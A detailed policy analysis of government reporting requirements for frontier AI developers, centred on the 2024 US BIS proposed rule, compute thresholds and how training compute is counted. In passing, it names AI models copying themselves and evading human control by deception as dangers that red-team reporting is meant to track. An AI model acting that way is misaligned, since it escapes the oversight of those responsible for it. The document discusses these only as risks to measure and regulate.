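# Government reporting of AI development: thresholds, timing and the secure handling of what companies submit

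## What governments ask AI developers to report, and why

Several governments require, or have proposed to require, companies building the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to tell a public authority what they are training, how they protect it and what their safety tests found. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect such reports, and in September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required them every quarter. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes a duty to notify. South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also require reporting.

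The models at issue are general-purpose ones, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or model weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so they are the main target for theft. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two main stages of development. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text by predicting the next word. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions and strengthens particular skills, such as coding. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, puts the usual length of training for the most advanced models at two to four months.

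### Why before release

A government that first hears of a model on its release day has had no time to prepare tests, and it cannot recall weights that anyone can already download. Erben and colleagues add that some harms from AI may be irreversible once a model is in use. The weights also need protection as soon as they are worth stealing, well before launch. Yet when Markus Anderljung and co-authors argued for mandatory reporting in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), governments knew little about AI models, and most of what they knew came from outside government. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) recounts that some leading developers promised the US government they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, but those promises were voluntary.

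BIS gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. It was acting under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information on whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS therefore wanted to know how many US companies were building these models, in case the government needed to stimulate more development. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, where an accident could kill someone, and whether attackers could disable or manipulate them. The bureau then raised the concern that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to make weapons.

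For that last purpose, BIS wanted the results of red-team testing, in which people, usually a dedicated team playing the attacker, make structured attempts to find a model's dangerous abilities or weaknesses. The tests it had in mind covered a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, and copy itself.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that reporting duties inform the regulator and also push companies to spend enough on understanding the risks of their own models.

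An early report describes a model that does not exist yet, and Erben and colleagues concede that what a developer can say before training may be of limited value for judging risk. But early reporting gives the authority time to prepare. If the authority needs four weeks to set up an evaluation, it has to hear of the model at least four weeks before the model is finished.

### Reports, licences and publication

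Under a reporting duty, the developer still decides whether to train or release a model, whereas a licence would require it to wait for permission. An authority that objects to what is reported needs some other legal power to intervene. The BIS proposal had no approval step. A notification in the EU has more consequences for the developer, because it normally confirms that the model belongs to a class with further duties, such as risk assessment and cybersecurity, but it is still not a request for permission.

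*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, distinguishing the scale of training above which a proposal would ban a model from the scale above which it would require a licence or monitoring. Three of the eight define both thresholds by total training operations, and in all three the threshold for a ban is a hundred times higher than the threshold for a licence or monitoring.

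A duty to publish differs from a duty to report to government in its audience. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists government, the public and civil society as possible recipients of a developer's disclosures, and the choice of recipient limits what a disclosure can include. A company can publish its general approach to safety, but publishing the details of how it guards its model weights would probably help a thief. California imposes both duties. Large developers there must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). In an audit, by contrast, someone inspects the company directly instead of relying on what it wrote.

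### Five choices in every reporting duty

Drafters of a reporting requirement must decide who has to report, what triggers a report, when it is due, what it must contain, where the authority will store it, and who may read it.

BIS proposed to require reports from US citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States and any organisation formed under US law, including universities and research centres. A rule of this kind can miss a foreign developer with many local customers. The EU's duty falls on whoever puts a model on sale or otherwise supplies it commercially in the Union, wherever that company is based. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the AI Act can therefore miss a model that its developer keeps for internal use. California and New York apply some duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

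Most of the rules require a report when training uses more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Owning hardware can also trigger a report. BIS wanted reports from owners of large computing clusters, even if they hadn't trained anything. These clusters are many AI chips linked by a fast network so that they can train one model together. An incident can also trigger an ad hoc report, which falls outside any regular schedule.

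Reporting deadlines can follow the calendar, as with BIS's quarterly dates, or an event, as with the EU's deadline of two weeks after a developer knows its model will cross the reporting threshold. Fixed dates are easy to plan around, but a lot of training can happen between them. Event-based deadlines bring reports in sooner, but developers and regulators may disagree about when the event took place.

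A notification, the first short message that a developer has crossed or will cross a threshold, may contain very little. The EU's notification must include an estimate of the computation to two significant figures and an explanation of how the developer reached it. Under the BIS proposal, developers would have submitted a notification and then answered questions about training plans, physical and digital security, ownership of the weights and red-team results.

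Governments must decide where to keep the information and who may read it. A file describing how each leading developer protects its weights, and the dangerous abilities found in testing, would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. Anderljung and co-authors called protection from adversaries critical to any reporting scheme. BIS promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

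These choices constrain one another. An earlier deadline means a less detailed report, and a more detailed report does more damage if it leaks. Heim and Koessler suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a crude measure of risk should trigger only light and provisional duties, and that heavier duties should wait for a better measure. Reporting is among the lighter duties, which is a large part of why governments have been willing to base it on a measure as rough as a count of operations.

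BIS published the draft rule and accepted written comments from anyone between 11 September and 11 October 2024. It particularly invited views on the thresholds, the quarterly schedule, and the collection and storage of the information companies submit.

### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and BIS counts that step as two operations. Because the totals are so large, they are written as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

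This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

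A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is approximately the number of operations training performs per parameter for each token, as the research group Epoch AI explains on its methods page, *Estimation*. The model first processes the token, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter.

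Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example because Meta published both inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta reports the same figure. It is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the BIS proposal, so the model falls under the EU rule but not the BIS one.

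The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. Erben and colleagues did the fuller calculation for this model and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. A larger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Estimates for these models should count only those active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does when it compares open models.

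A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak actually achieved, which is typically between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming they achieved 40% of that peak, they would have needed about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the usual two to four months. Developers can therefore use each method to check the other, and Erben and colleagues want them to report both. The same arithmetic explains the interest in clusters. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, the size BIS proposed as its trigger, would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days if it ran at 40% of its peak.

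There is less agreement on which operations to count in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that later tuning usually adds around 1% and that developers repeat it too often to keep re-measuring. That figure is out of date. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 20% for post-training in R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include post-training and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data that is later discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must therefore count the computation for all 100. The guidelines exclude red-teaming and other evaluations.

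The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't change which thresholds Llama 3.1 405B crosses, since the range runs from about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 floating-point operations. For a model close to a threshold, the margin and the counting rules could determine whether the developer has to report anything.

### Why rule-makers like compute

Compute can serve as an early reporting trigger because developers can estimate it before training, whereas benchmark scores require a trained model and user numbers require a released one. A developer must reserve and pay for thousands of chips, which it will not do without a good idea of how many operations it is buying. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to keep tracking the total if the first estimate is below the threshold. Erben and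 colleagues think a developer would typically be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts, though they had little public information to go on.

Compute is also a single number that developers can calculate from records they already keep. It is fairly hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, whereas it could lower its score on a particular test without giving up much. Compute also tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These figures assume a rental price they admit is optimistic, and they exclude staff and earlier experiments. Few university groups or start-ups spend that much on one run, so thresholds at these levels spare most of them. But by the estimate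 they cite, the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller developers.

One claimed advantage, that outsiders can check a developer's computing figure, remains mostly theoretical. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical ways to verify such rules, finds that the regimes it examined still rely on companies' own declarations, with no independent technical means of checking the figure or finding undeclared runs.

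Whether compute identifies the right models is a separate dispute. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend it, call it a crude proxy for risk and want it only as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds generally as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. If a reporting threshold captures a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because the authority may never hear of it.

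## The US Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal

The BIS proposal began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or demonstrating an intent to develop them, had to keep the government informed about their training, model weights and red-team results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power.

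"Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the order, a dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data instead of learning from labels added by people). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards meant to keep users away from these abilities.

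Because nobody can test an untrained model for dangerous abilities, technical thresholds determine in practice which models are subject to reporting. The order required the Commerce Secretary to set these thresholds after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and it included provisional thresholds to apply until then.

The 90 days ran out on 28 January 2024. Two days earlier, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model". Taken literally, her statement covers far more models than the order did.

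The January survey gathered information once, but Biden had asked for it "on an ongoing basis", so BIS still needed a standing rule. The bureau called the January survey a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), its press release announcing the draft rule. The draft, published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, would have added a new section, § 702.7, to the regulations under which BIS already surveyed defence-related industries. Companies that had answered the January survey in full would have reported only what had changed since then.

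### The two triggers

BIS kept the order's two triggers, one for training and one for hardware, but changed the details of both.

| | Provisional condition in the order | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
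| Cluster: network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster: location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Cluster: theoretical peak | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |

The training trigger applies to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. Read literally, this includes training a very large weather model with no dangerous abilities. The preamble, the agency's explanation printed ahead of the legal text, describes the rule as intended for dual-use foundation models, and BIS's follow-up questions are mostly about those. But the weather model's developer would still have had to send the first notification.

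The order counted the operations that went into a model, while BIS counted those in a training run, which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for post-training. The model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which crosses the order's threshold. If the two stages are separate runs, neither crosses BIS's threshold, and the draft has no rule for adding them together. This would have mattered little when post-training was 1% of the total, but it matters more at 20%. Public commenters also disputed whether 10^26 was the right threshold.

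The hardware trigger is easier to picture as a number of chips. A cluster's theoretical peak is the sum of its chips' rated speeds. The H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second applies to 16-bit numbers, a common format for training large models, and gives:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

The words "without sparsity" exclude the doubled ratings that Nvidia quotes for a mode that skips some multiplications by zero. But BIS did not specify a number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for much of their training, so an owner who counted 8-bit operations would reach the trigger with roughly 50,000 chips.

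Both thresholds are high. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B had a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, a sixth of the threshold BIS proposed for clusters. Running at 40% of that peak, they could pass 10^26 operations in about six months. The developer would have had to report that training run, even though the cluster was below the hardware threshold. The hardware threshold mattered most for companies that own chips and rent them out, which may never train a large model themselves.

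Both versions of the cluster definition require machines "transitively connected" by a fast network, meaning that if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. BIS narrowed the definition by tripling the minimum network speed, but widened it by dropping the requirement that the machines sit in one data centre, so a cluster could span several buildings. It is unclear how far apart the buildings could be, because the links still had to be "data center networking".

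A smaller change of wording could have exempted some owners from reporting. The order covered anyone who possesses a large cluster, but the draft's legal text covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. This arguably leaves out a company that already owned such a cluster and was not enlarging it. BIS probably did not intend this, since the preamble refers to companies that "possess" clusters.

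The order had set a reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, that was a thousand times lower than the general one. BIS left these models to "a separate survey" and set no date for it. Under the draft rule, developers of biological models would have had to report only if a training run exceeded the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

The proposed rule covered the foreign branches of American companies, which are legally part of those companies. It did not mention subsidiaries, which are legally separate from their parent companies, and the law firm Steptoe (2024) inferred that BIS did not mean to cover them. A subsidiary formed under US law would have had to report in its own right. A subsidiary formed abroad seems to have been outside the rule, so an American parent could perhaps have avoided reporting a training run by having a foreign subsidiary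 do it.

When it published the draft, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It needed the figure to certify that the rule would not burden many small businesses, and it described all the companies concerned as well-resourced technology firms. The range included zero because, according to BIS, the order's minimum threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", a claim for which it cited data published by Epoch AI in April 2024. The rule was therefore aimed mainly at the next generation of models. BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as AI advanced, but said it might limit the number by updating them.

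### The calendar and the questions

Reporting would have started with an emailed notification to BIS, due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notification would have had to identify the covered activities planned for the following six months, so the one due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. Because the due dates were three months apart, a training run planned well ahead would have appeared in two notifications before it began. Commenters addressed the frequency of these notifications and the workload.

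The preamble and the legal text are not fully consistent about what a notification covers. According to the preamble, companies would report activities from the quarter and those planned for the six months after it. In the legal text, the notification requirement includes anyone who "engages in" a covered activity, but the paragraph on what the notification must identify mentions only planned activities.

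A company might decide on 20 April to start a training run that it had not planned on 15 April, and finish it on 10 July. The April notification could not have included the run, and by 15 July the run would be over and so no longer planned. Under the preamble, the company would have to report it in July, but on a strict reading of the legal text it could leave the run out. Steptoe read the duty as covering both past and planned activities, which is surely what BIS meant. The gap is also narrower than it looks, because developers usually have to arrange for thousands of chips well before a large run. But only the legal text is binding, and BIS could have closed the gap by adding a few words to the final rule.

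Steptoe noted that the first email could be fairly general and had no standard format. Companies then had 30 calendar days to answer BIS's follow-up questions. If BIS told a company that a notification or an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days from that notice to resubmit, and BIS could repeat this until it was satisfied. Companies had seven days to answer questions that only clarified an earlier answer, though they could ask for more time.

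BIS set no deadline for itself. If it had sent its questions a week after an April notification, the answers would have been due on 22 May. If it had then requested one round of corrections and one of clarifications, taking a week over each step, the exchange would have lasted until 26 June, less than three weeks before the next notification. A training run that started in late April might have been nearly finished by then.

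The questions had to address four subjects:

- current or planned training and development, including the physical and digital security that protects the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and who holds the model weights, and how they protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, together with what the company did about them;
- other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

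Section 4.2 of Biden's order contains only the first three subjects, though the proposal's preamble lists the fourth as if the order required it too. The fourth is the broadest, and BIS also reserved the right to ask about other subjects. The list omits the location and capacity of clusters, which the order did require, so BIS would have had to use that reserved right to ask a cluster owner even these basic questions.

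This left companies unable to tell from the rule itself what they would have to submit. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that supported the proposal, asked BIS in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) to describe the required information more clearly in the final version. How BIS would store the answers was also undecided.

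The draft did not require companies to carry out red-team tests, so a developer that had done none would have had no results to send. Steptoe pointed out that BIS also could not order a company to change its security or testing. Steptoe still expected some companies to review their practices, because their answers might influence later policy.

A company that had notified BIS and then stopped training would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had no covered activities. After a last notification in April 2025, for example, these confirmations would have run from July 2025 to January 2027. After the seventh, the company could have stopped reporting until it again had something to report. The preamble instead describes the seven reports as confirming that nothing has changed since the last report. This is a different test, because a company that trains at a steady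 pace may have no changes but still have covered activities. A company that had never crossed a threshold would not have had to confirm anything.

### Could a defence-supply law support AI safety reports?

BIS's power to demand information from private companies came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, since an executive order cannot create such a power by itself. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to require reports and records, to inspect premises and to take sworn testimony. The power extends to any person, as far as the president considers necessary or appropriate for administering the act, and expressly covers industry studies of the kind BIS already ran. A 2012 executive order delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS.

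The Defense Production Act is about supply, but Biden's officials described the AI reports in terms of safety. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) recounts that President Trump used the act during the Covid-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods and increase the production of critical supplies. On the AI reports, *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024), by the law firm Mintz, quotes White House adviser Ben Buchanan as saying that the authorities wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The White House fact sheet of January 2024, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, likewise singled out safety test results as the information that developers now had to give the Commerce Department.

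The questions add to the doubt. BIS's usual industry surveys ask about employment, finances, supply chains, production and research, with a few extra questions to suit the industry. Questions about whether a chatbot can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon are of a different kind, and BIS planned to ask them every quarter with no end date. On this view, the administration wanted a safety-reporting law, did not have one, and used the closest statute that let it demand information.

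BIS tied every question to a defence need. It noted that defence suppliers already use AI in aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites, radar and software that detects cyberattacks, and argued that foundation models could improve all of these products. Other countries are trying to build such models into their own defences, so BIS reasoned that American suppliers must do the same to stay competitive. The act treats the competitiveness of American industry as part of its ability to support the national defence. BIS used this need to justify its questions about the number, reliability and security of the models. It justified its questions about dangerous abilities by saying that the government might have to invest in industry's capacity to counter them or make sure that safeguards against theft and misuse were in place.

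The statute supports some of BIS's questions better than others. A count of developers belongs in an industry study. Whether a model is reliable enough to go into a missile launcher is also a question about supply, although BIS would have asked it about every model above the threshold, including those that no defence supplier would ever buy. The link to supply is weakest for the tests on biological weapons, which show what an enemy could do with a product rather than whether American industry can provide it. The statute's definition of national defence includes homeland security, however, which gives BIS some support. The power to collect information is also very broad, and answering questions is much less of a burden than being ordered to manufacture something. BIS probably had the stronger argument on the wording alone, though a court might well have objected to indefinite quarterly reporting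 on safety tests.

The Center for AI Policy suggested that BIS, when explaining the draft rule, name the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, alongside national defence, as Biden's order had done. That would have given the questions about cyberattacks a more direct justification. The group also proposed that BIS meet regularly with the Defense Department's AI office to learn which developments mattered for military use, which would have made the defence purpose more than a legal formality.

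Its larger request was for Congress to authorise the reporting requirements explicitly. A statute written for AI would have made the argument over the 1950 act unnecessary. It would also have lasted longer, because a new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office but needs Congress to repeal a law.

### Revocation and formal status

President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to US leadership in AI. It directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

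BIS had not issued a final rule by then, and a proposed rule is not binding. The revocation also ended the order's provisional thresholds, so no company had a continuing duty to report under either document. The Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation predate Biden's order and were unaffected, so BIS could in principle still have surveyed AI companies. But the proposed rule cited Biden's order as part of its legal authority and took most of its contents from the order. To finish the rule, BIS would have had to rewrite the justification under a president who had just rejected the policy behind it.

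Revoking the order did not formally withdraw the proposal. Federal agencies list the rules they are working on in the Unified Agenda, which normally comes out twice a year. In the fall 2024 edition, BIS had already moved the reporting rule to the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The next edition, the first of the new administration, still listed the rule at that stage, according to the same outlet's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), published in September 2025, almost eight months after the revocation.

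That listing is weak evidence that anyone at BIS meant to finish the rule. The same edition included an entry for rescinding another Biden-era measure, the AI diffusion rule on chip exports, so the new leadership had clearly reviewed part of the list. But BIS had already issued the diffusion rule and needed a formal act to undo it, whereas it could simply leave an unfinished proposal alone.

Later summaries do not establish whether BIS has withdrawn the proposal. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reviewed the Commerce Department's 2026 agenda and did not list the reporting rule as either pending or withdrawn. However, the firm selects rules that affect international trade, and a domestic reporting duty might not qualify. The official record is the entry for the rule's identification number, RIN 0694-AJ55, on Reginfo.gov, the government site that houses the Unified Agenda. If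 BIS has withdrawn the proposal, the entry should appear under "completed" actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that this heading covers both withdrawn and finished rules. A rule on which an agency expects to do nothing for a year goes under "long-term" actions.

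## The dispute over the compute threshold

Biden's order did not explain why reporting should begin at 10^26 operations, and BIS adopted the same number. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticized the lack of justification two months before the draft rule came out. The most likely explanation is that 10^26 was just above the compute used to train the largest models of the time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that supporters of a California bill with the same threshold mostly defended it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

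The groups that wrote to BIS about the threshold in October 2024 generally accepted that the government should collect some information. They disagreed about what should trigger a report and how anyone would check it.

### Performance as the trigger

Two models with the same abilities pose much the same danger, no matter how many operations it took to train them. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington technology think tank, therefore asked BIS to replace the compute threshold with a performance threshold that would change as AI did. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* also argued that the rule would have two offices of the Commerce Department sorting the same models by different standards. The department's AI Safety Institute had published draft guidelines in July 2024 that judged models by their capabilities.

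A performance threshold is hard to apply because BIS wanted developers to report training runs before they began. A developer could try to forecast how a planned model will perform, but Hooker, whom the centre cites in support of its position, argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting specific abilities from scale. If she is right, a developer can't say in April whether a model it will train in July will cross the threshold.

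The second problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raise is that a rule triggered by finding a dangerous ability gives companies a reason not to look for one. This would be especially damaging now, because the public depends on the developers' own research for most of what it knows about these risks.

Both objections are weaker once a model exists and the developer must already test it. Heim and Koessler would use compute to select which models to examine, then capability tests to determine what the developer must do about them. The centre still prefers a single definition. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, which the centre published in 2026, Maldonado wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a capability-based definition and keep it current. That would settle who chooses the tests, but a developer still couldn't run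 them until it had a trained model.

Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is available somewhat earlier than benchmark scores. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies use it to set common limits on their own progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also pointed out that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code and solve science problems. A trigger based on loss alone would miss those gains.

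The Center for Data Innovation also objected to BIS's questions about the "ownership and possession" of model weights. Open-source projects may have contributors in many countries and no obvious owner, and anyone can hold a copy of public weights. The centre feared that reporting duties would deter volunteers. This risk seems small for most projects, since only somebody who trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to report, and Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for such a run would cost $70 million. Whoever paid for them could tell BIS that the weights were public. The objection is stronger for decentralised training, in which many participants contribute hardware to one model. Hooker thinks tracing computation there may be infeasible, and BIS's draft had no rule for deciding which participant should report.

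### A fixed number in a moving field

MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, agreed that compute is an imperfect measure. It told BIS to keep using it anyway, for want of a better one, and to revise the threshold regularly. Its main reason for revision was algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that get more ability out of the same number of operations. According to MIRI, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After *t* months, then, a developer can match what once took 10^26 operations with:

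10^26 × (1/2)^(t/8)

Three halvings in two years reduce 10^26 to an eighth, or 1.25 × 10^25. BIS would have had to lower its threshold to that level by October 2026 to keep covering models with the same abilities.

A single halving time is a simplification. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In an example with invented numbers, one such method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements behave like this, small experiments understate the savings at the frontier, and small developers benefit less from these improvements than large ones do.

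Heim and Koessler would raise the threshold if models above it turned out to be fairly harmless, or if it began to cover developers who could not bear the burden. The second reason conflicts with MIRI's advice. If a training run costs $70 million today, then in two years, on MIRI's figure, the same ability will need an eighth of the operations, and each operation will cost about half as much, so the run will cost roughly $4.4 million. A threshold lowered to keep covering the same ability would therefore reach companies with a sixteenth of the money.

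Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on which risk the government wants to track. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when better models exist, and the threshold has to fall to keep track of that ability. If the aim is to monitor the newest and least understood models, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. BIS wanted to do both, but a single threshold cannot serve both aims for long.

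The Center for AI Policy supported compute as an "interim and evolving threshold", which leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. MIRI wanted BIS to base its revisions partly on the reports it received. Those reports would have been of limited help in deciding whether to lower the threshold, because they would have come only from developers already above it. BIS would have needed another source to learn what smaller runs could do.

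### Ability that the count misses

If algorithmic progress were the only problem, an authority could manage it by lowering the threshold every year or so. It is harder to correct for methods that make a model more capable while adding little to the counted compute, or that use compute nobody counts.

Post-training has changed the most. A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has confirmed neither. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 think for longer. Epoch believes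 that spending the same extra compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. A simple total of training compute gives operations in pre-training and reasoning training the same weight.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The student learns more from each example than it would in ordinary pre-training, because the teacher gives it a score for every possible next word instead of only the word that actually came next. Epoch gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Much of the student's ability comes from the computation that went into the teacher, which rules that count only the student's own training run leave out. But adding the teacher's whole run to every student's total would be too broad, because every small model distilled from a large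 one would then cross the threshold. Maldonado notes that New York's legislature originally covered distilled models in its AI law but removed them in March 2026.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, after training. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold might become as powerful this way as models above it. The gains level off unless researchers do substantial work to extend them, so a model of GPT-4's level might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. But the threshold is difficult to fix, because a total that included inference would depend on how people use the model. A developer that files a report before training doesn't yet know how people will use the model, and may never know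 once it has published the weights.

Heim and Koessler knew of these effects when they recommended counting pre-training alone. They cite an estimate that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They recommended allowing for this when choosing the threshold, and testing the finished model with all its improvements in place. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That range runs from below the BIS threshold to above it, so choosing a single number that allows for later improvements involves a lot of uncertainty.

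### A common way of counting

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wanted developers to count compute consistently, and it pointed BIS to the method of the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by large AI companies. It also said the term "training run" was unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report. It did not ask BIS to drop the compute trigger.

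The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* starts from the principle that what matters is the number of operations that add to a model's ability. From this it derives several rules:

- An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers.
- Operations that a developer repeats only to save memory do not count.
- Branches of a model that the developer discards do not count.
- Separately trained models that work together, such as a chatbot and its safety filter, count separately unless the developer has also trained them jointly.
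- Approximations are acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5%.

If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in each period (for example, every six months).

The memory rule can determine whether a developer has to report at all. During training, the computer normally stores intermediate results from the forward pass through the model and reuses them in the backward pass. To save memory, a developer can discard these results and recalculate them. Recalculating everything raises the number of operations per parameter and token from about six to about eight. Counting every operation the chips perform would then move a run from 8 × 10^25 operations by the forum's method, which is below the BIS threshold, to 1.07 × 10^26, which is above it.

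Heim and Koessler also recommend the forum's guidance, but they doubt that the details matter much while the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold every year. At that pace, a difference of a third equals about two and a half months of growth. This argument works well for developers at the frontier, who will soon pass the threshold under any method, but less well for a company that intends to stay just below it.

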